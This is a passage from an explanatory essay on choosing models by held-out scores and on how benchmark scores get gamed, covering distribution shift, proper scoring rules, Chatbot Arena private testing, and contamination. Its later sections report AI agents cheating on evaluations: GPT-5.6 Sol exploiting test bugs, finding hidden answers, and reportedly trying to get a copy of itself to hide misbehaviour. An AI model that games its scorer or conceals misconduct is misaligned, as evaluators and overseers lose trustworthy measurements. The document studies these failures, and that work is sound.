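The last factor measures how closely the shift lines up with the model's weights. If the shift's direction is unrelated to the model, this factor is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny when there are thousands of dimensions. That leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, ordinary accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% fall to 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%, so the models stay in the same order.

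A shortcut breaks the assumption behind this result. When the ink stops being informative, the shift acts on the feature the model relies on, so the last factor can be large and differ between models. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be far from linear if someone chooses the direction of the shift with knowledge of the models.

They also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so ordinary accuracy was almost useless for choosing between them.

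In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found the opposite relation in the same data. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks many times, varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data. Within most networks, versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they trained classifiers to rely on different features, because those classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies.

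Earlier studies could have missed the reversed relation because of the models they compared. The relation disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models that had trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Teney and colleagues later reported reversed relations in several real datasets. But ordinary accuracy varied very little among their ordinary models, so the reversal matters mainly when choosing between models whose scores are nearly equal.

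Noisy training data may be another cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise combined with many irrelevant features can make the relation negative.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, take the straight lines as evidence that most leading benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts, rather than that harmful shortcuts are rare. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, and show that a strong positive relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy shouldn't appear when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks show such a relation. They suggest looking for data from natural disruptions, such as a pandemic.

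This is a good reason not to take a straight line on a benchmark as proof that models avoid shortcuts, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common in use. If a benchmark's shifts are typical of those a user will meet, the user can rely on its ranking of models even if the benchmark is a poor test for shortcuts.

In the companion paper, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues look for failures hidden by averages. In one experiment, 1,800 models learned to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays from four collections. Their accuracy on a fifth collection rose with their ordinary accuracy (correlation 0.86). The researchers then used an optimisation program to search the fifth collection for a large group of cases in which this correlation was as negative as possible. They found a group of 55,000 cases, 77% of the collection, in which it was −0.60.

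Both correlations can be right because overall accuracy is an average. Better models must have gained far more accuracy on the remaining 23% of cases than they lost on the 55,000.

There is fairly strong evidence that models do worse on some X-rays as their ordinary accuracy improves. Although the researchers chose the cases to produce this result, they measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the choice, and groups of cases chosen at random still had strongly positive correlations. The selected group also had almost the same share of normal X-rays as the full collection (39% against 38%), so the result doesn't come from models becoming more likely to classify an X-ray as normal. The evidence that shortcuts are the cause, as the researchers believe, is weaker.

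Such groups varied greatly in size. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest group with a clearly negative relation contained only 6% of the target cases. The preprint calls the positive relation "often an artifact" of averaging, but the published version by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it can be one.

A hospital that will use one model on everyone can sensibly choose it by ordinary accuracy, because the correlation of 0.86 is the relevant one. But the models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. A hospital that treats many such patients should compare models on them separately.

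### Evolution in changing environments

The same question arises in biology. Natural selection keeps organisms that did well in past environments, so it is puzzling that their descendants sometimes adapt quickly to new ones.

*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) studied this with simulated organisms. A network of genes controlled how each organism developed. The environment kept switching between a few target forms, and organisms closer to the current target were more likely to survive. All the targets belonged to a larger family of forms with a common structure, like different combinations of the same parts. The researchers then tested how readily the evolved organisms could produce forms from this family that had never been targets.

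Some populations overfitted, and their gene networks became good at producing the past targets but not new ones. Others captured the structure those targets shared, so small genetic changes recombined the parts into new and useful forms. Noise in the environment and a penalty on complex gene networks encouraged generalisation, as similar measures do in machine learning.

Evolution could do this without foresight because the new environments had the same structure as the old ones. The simulation isn't evidence that varied environments prepare a population for conditions that lack this structure. An organism that depended on a feature common to all its past environments could fail when that feature was missing, as the ink classifier could.

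### What the held-out data must contain

Held-out selection favours robust models only if the validation data include the kind of change that will occur in use. Having more domains isn't enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) shows this with Coloured MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the typical accuracy when the researchers added another training domain in which colour had its usual relation to the label, but came much closer to it when they instead added a domain in which the relation was reversed.

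The choice of model also depends on how we combine the scores from different domains. Suppose we have held-out cases from ten clinics and the ink is uninformative in one of them. The shortcut's average accuracy is 90.5%, slightly above the causal feature's 90%. If we instead choose the model with the best score in its worst clinic, we choose the causal feature, which scores 90% there against the shortcut's 50%. We then lose 5 points of accuracy in each of the other nine clinics. Under this rule, one clinic with many wrong labels can also decide the result.

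If the clinics are a random sample of the clinics that will use the model, we can apply the earlier guarantee with clinics in place of cases. The sample size is then the number of clinics, however many patients each one has. For a single model tested in five new clinics, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 61 points on its average accuracy. A margin of 10 points takes about 185 clinics. These margins are wider than necessary when clinics are similar, but five clinics are too few to establish that they are.

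Instead of sampling, we can make an assumption about what won't change. If we know that ink has no medical meaning, we can remove it from the pictures or add it at random during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe altering the training data as a way to remove features, and say it should help if the alterations happen to cancel the shortcuts that vary between domains. We can't use held-out data from the original source to confirm that we removed the right feature, because removing a shortcut lowers the score on that data.

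Labelling a few cases from the place where the model will be used is often the solution that takes the least effort. Even with a million more lesions from the original source, we would still choose the shortcut, but with only 20 labelled lesions from the new clinic, we would choose the causal feature more than 99% of the time.

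## Gaming the score

The last premise of the selection argument is that the score measures what the user wants and rises only through better prediction. This premise can fail without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose an automatic search writes programs, and 1% of them contain a bug that produces a perfect validation score. The chance that at least one program has the bug is 63% after 100 programs and 99% after 500. The search will keep a program with the bug because it selects on the score alone. Developers and AI agents who look for ways to raise a score can find such flaws much faster.

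### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A well-chosen score can at least remove the incentive to misreport beliefs. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. The table gives the expected loss, calculated from that belief, for four probabilities the forecaster could report. Absolute error is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

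| Reported chance of rain | Log loss in bits | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimises its expected log loss or squared error by reporting the probability it believes. Absolute error isn't proper, because the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

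The proof for the logarithmic score is short. If someone believes that the possible outcomes have probabilities pᵢ but reports qᵢ, Jensen's inequality gives

Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ log Σ qᵢ = log 1 = 0

The left side is the expected gain from reporting q instead of p, so misreporting never helps on average. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2013) traces this result back at least to a 1969 paper by Winkler.

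The proof assumes that the forecaster makes only one report, that the report is scored whatever the outcome, and that the forecaster wants the best average score and can't affect the outcome. The first two assumptions fail when a developer can choose what to publish. For one toss of a fair coin, the developer could build one model that gives heads a probability of 99% and another that gives tails 99%, then publish whichever did better. The published model's loss is 0.01 bits, while a model that gives the true probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. Doing the same for ten tosses takes 1,024 models, one for each possible sequence.

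Giving a prize only for the best score also gives entrants a reason to misreport their beliefs. If everyone believes that the chance of rain is 70% and all the other entrants report 70%, someone who reports 71% wins outright whenever it rains. A system that can change the recorded outcome of a coin toss can get a perfect score by predicting heads with certainty and then recording heads.

### When to withhold data from modellers

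Schorfheide and Wolpin ask whether someone who pays for a model should withhold data from the people building it. In their example, a government has tested a school-attendance subsidy at one level and wants to know what doubling it would do. It hires two modellers with different theories of how families respond and pays each according to how well their model fits.

The best prediction uses all the data, so the government should give the modellers everything if they were certain to be honest. But a modeller who sees all the outcomes can adjust the model until it fits them. The payment depends on the marginal likelihood, which penalises flexible models only if the modeller fixes the prior before seeing the data. A modeller can instead centre the prior on the values that fit best, and drop any part of the theory that worsens the fit. Under mild conditions, this raises the reported marginal likelihood.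 An explicit penalty on the number of parameters wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to the final model and not to the earlier versions the modeller tried.

The government's alternative has three steps.

1. It gives the modellers only some of the outcomes.
2. Each modeller states a probability distribution for the subsidy's effect as measured in the full data, and the government pays them by the logarithmic score.
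3. The government chooses the model with the better score, then releases the remaining data so that the modeller can estimate it again.

The modellers can't fit outcomes they haven't seen, so they get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. However, this leaves the government with less information for comparing the models.

In a simulation with 1,000 families, half of whom received the subsidy, withholding data produced much smaller losses than releasing everything. It was best to withhold half of the outcomes and give the modellers data on only subsidised families or only unsubsidised ones. If the modellers received an equal mixture, it was best to withhold about 70%. Releasing too little data made the modellers' estimates poor, while releasing too much didn't leave enough to compare the models.

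Most of the loss from releasing everything came from how the modellers adjusted their models to improve the fit. Each theory linked the effect of the subsidy to the effect of some characteristic of the family, and the modellers dropped this link. Their estimates then nearly matched the simple difference between subsidised and unsubsidised families, which the government could have calculated itself. Choosing the wrong theory accounted for less of the loss, since the two models kept almost the same ranking after the adjustments.

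Schorfheide and Wolpin acknowledge that the figure of one half depends on the numbers in their simulation. Even under the best split, selection picked the model favoured by an honest analysis of all the data only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The 65% is an average over plausible sizes of the subsidy's effect. Their model also assumes that neither modeller's pay depends on the other's predictions. If the government gave one contract to the higher scorer, the modellers would again have a reason to exaggerate, as in the rain example.

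### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, scaled so that a language model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and could then publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

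How much this raised scores is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently. In one place they give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above it. The two gains therefore imply standard deviations among versions of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The objection seems right, since the simulated gain depends on the assumed spread.

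Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from ordinary noise, which is the winner's curse again. If the reported margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 equally good models would be about 22 points too high on average.

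LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the score by about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The two calculations are compatible, since more votes make each score less noisy. If the early votes stay in the total, another 3,000 votes would halve the gain. LMArena said it would label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and would keep the label until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

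New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the versions may also differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. For a user who wants the model that voters prefer, choosing the version they like most is ordinary selection, provided the company releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues say nothing guaranteed this. Comparing companies is also misleading if one has chosen from 27 versions and another has submitted only one.

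The two sides disagree about who could run private tests. LMArena says any provider could, under a policy it published in March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues say only some providers knew they could. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and ran some of the private tests for the study, while LMArena was defending its own product. The evidence that companies tested many versions privately is stronger than the evidence about how much this changed the ranking, because the researchers never saw the private versions' final scores.

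Companies can also train on the prompts that visitors send to their models. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

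### Small models that beat the leaders

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), Hasan, Babar and colleagues showed how far a developer can raise a model's score by training on public test questions. They trained small language models, of at most 220 million parameters, on the test sets of HELM Lite, a public benchmark with ten tasks. In one experiment, they trained each model on nine of the test sets and held out the tenth.

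A model with 69 million parameters beat the best published score on all nine of the tasks it had trained on. These are some of its results:

| Task | Best model on the leaderboard | Small model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
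| OpenBookQA (science, not trained on) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The model's score of zero on OpenBookQA, the unseen task, is worse than random guessing, since each question offers four answers. The model presumably failed even to answer in the expected form. But a simple average over all ten tasks would still rank it first, at 84%. A hypothetical model that matched the best published score on every task would average 77%.

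Hasan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate worst case that is unlikely to resemble normal practice. It shows that the scores don't prevent cheating, but not how often developers cheat. These models would be easy to expose, because they fail on any new question. A developer who added memorised answers to a competent model would be harder to catch, since that model would do reasonably well on new questions too.

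### AI agents and their scorers

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code may be able to influence the program that scores it. The simplest case is an agent that calculates its own validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute part of the gap between validation and test performance in Kaggle contests to agents "gaming" these self-reported scores. They also mention programs that misread an agent's output and record the wrong score.

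The agents' results improved when a separate program scored them, though this change also removed accidental bugs and inconsistent data splits. Separating the agent from the scorer is harder when the task itself requires the agent to explore a computer system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that contained the expected answer.

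METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, so its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
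| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

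The treatment of cheating can also determine which model someone selects. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind Claude Mythos, a competing model. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, so the conclusion isn't fully independent.

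METR thinks the cheating rate depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model, so another evaluator might have found a higher or lower rate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation scored them.

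### Hidden tests

The most common defence is to keep the test questions secret. This would have prevented anyone from training the small models on HELM Lite. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend hiding the questions and answers while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which has a public design but keeps its questions secret until the test.

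Economic theory offers an explanation of why some secrecy helps. If an evaluator measures two skills and publishes the weight of each, a developer can put all its effort into whichever skill raises its total score most easily. If the evaluator instead announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, a developer who dislikes risk has to work on both skills. In one model, this works better than any fully transparent rule when the developer also knows more than the evaluator about which skill it can improve easily. In other models, openness can be better if developers respond to it by making real improvements.

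Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. An organisation that runs a private benchmark and sells services to the companies it ranks might favour its clients, and nobody else could examine the questions. A neutral tester reduces this risk. Truong and colleagues give the example of NIST, which has tested face-recognition systems on secret data and often kept the data secret after publishing the results.

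Keeping test questions secret does not conceal their usual style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena, even though nobody knows in advance what the next user will ask.

### Why saturation is a different problem

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that private test sets did little to prevent it. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models are close to the highest achievable score. The finding may not mean that secrecy fails to prevent gaming, because a benchmark can also become saturated when models get better at the task.

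Saturation can happen without gaming. If five models have all learned to solve 98% of a set of problems, the scores are accurate but no longer help anyone choose between the models. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task. Gaming makes a score higher than the model's ability justifies, and it can occur on a benchmark that is far from saturated. In the HELM Lite experiment, the small model scored 99.5% on LegalBench, where the best honest score was 75.7%. Hiding the questions can prevent that kind of cheating, but it can't prevent saturation that happens because models get better at the task.

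The evidence about private tests is also thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The number of saturated benchmarks depends on how the researchers measured uncertainty. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with its standard error, but calculated that error as if the test had √n questions instead of n. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

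Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth-ranked model 88% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The index treats this as a test of 100 questions and gives a saturation of 0.82 out of 1, which counts as high. With the real number of questions, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is nearly zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

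### Limited feedback and full disclosure

Limiting feedback, as the Ladder does, defends against attacks that combine information from many submissions, but not against a developer who already has the answers or an agent that can access the scoring program.

Limiting the feedback developers receive conflicts with the main remedy for selective reporting. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version a company tests, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then see how many versions the winning company had tested. But publishing more scores gives developers more information to adapt to, and Allouah and Duchi found that richer feedback made their attacks more successful. A leaderboard could reduce this conflict by publishing the number of versions tested straight away and their individual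 scores only after it retires the questions.

### New questions and outside scorers

New questions make memorised answers useless, but they don't fix faulty scoring. A scoring program that accepts wrong answers will accept them on new questions too. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, but companies could still publish only their best results.

Developers cannot choose the split, the metric or the attempt that counts if an outside scorer decides in advance which model to test and publishes whatever it finds. Publishing every finding is hard when the scorer depends on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information,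 and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Outside scoring also has to keep the scorer out of the system's reach. This is easy with a model that only makes predictions, because the evaluator can send it the inputs, collect its answers and compare them with the truth on another computer. If an agent needs broad access to do its task, the evaluator may have to inspect what it did as well as what it produced.

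If developers keep changing a model until testers detect no cheating, the final model may have stopped cheating or may just hide it better. METR raises this concern about future models, partly because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was therefore somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour. It supports OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The reasoning is somewhat like held-out data, since it is more informative about cheating if nobody has used it to train the model.
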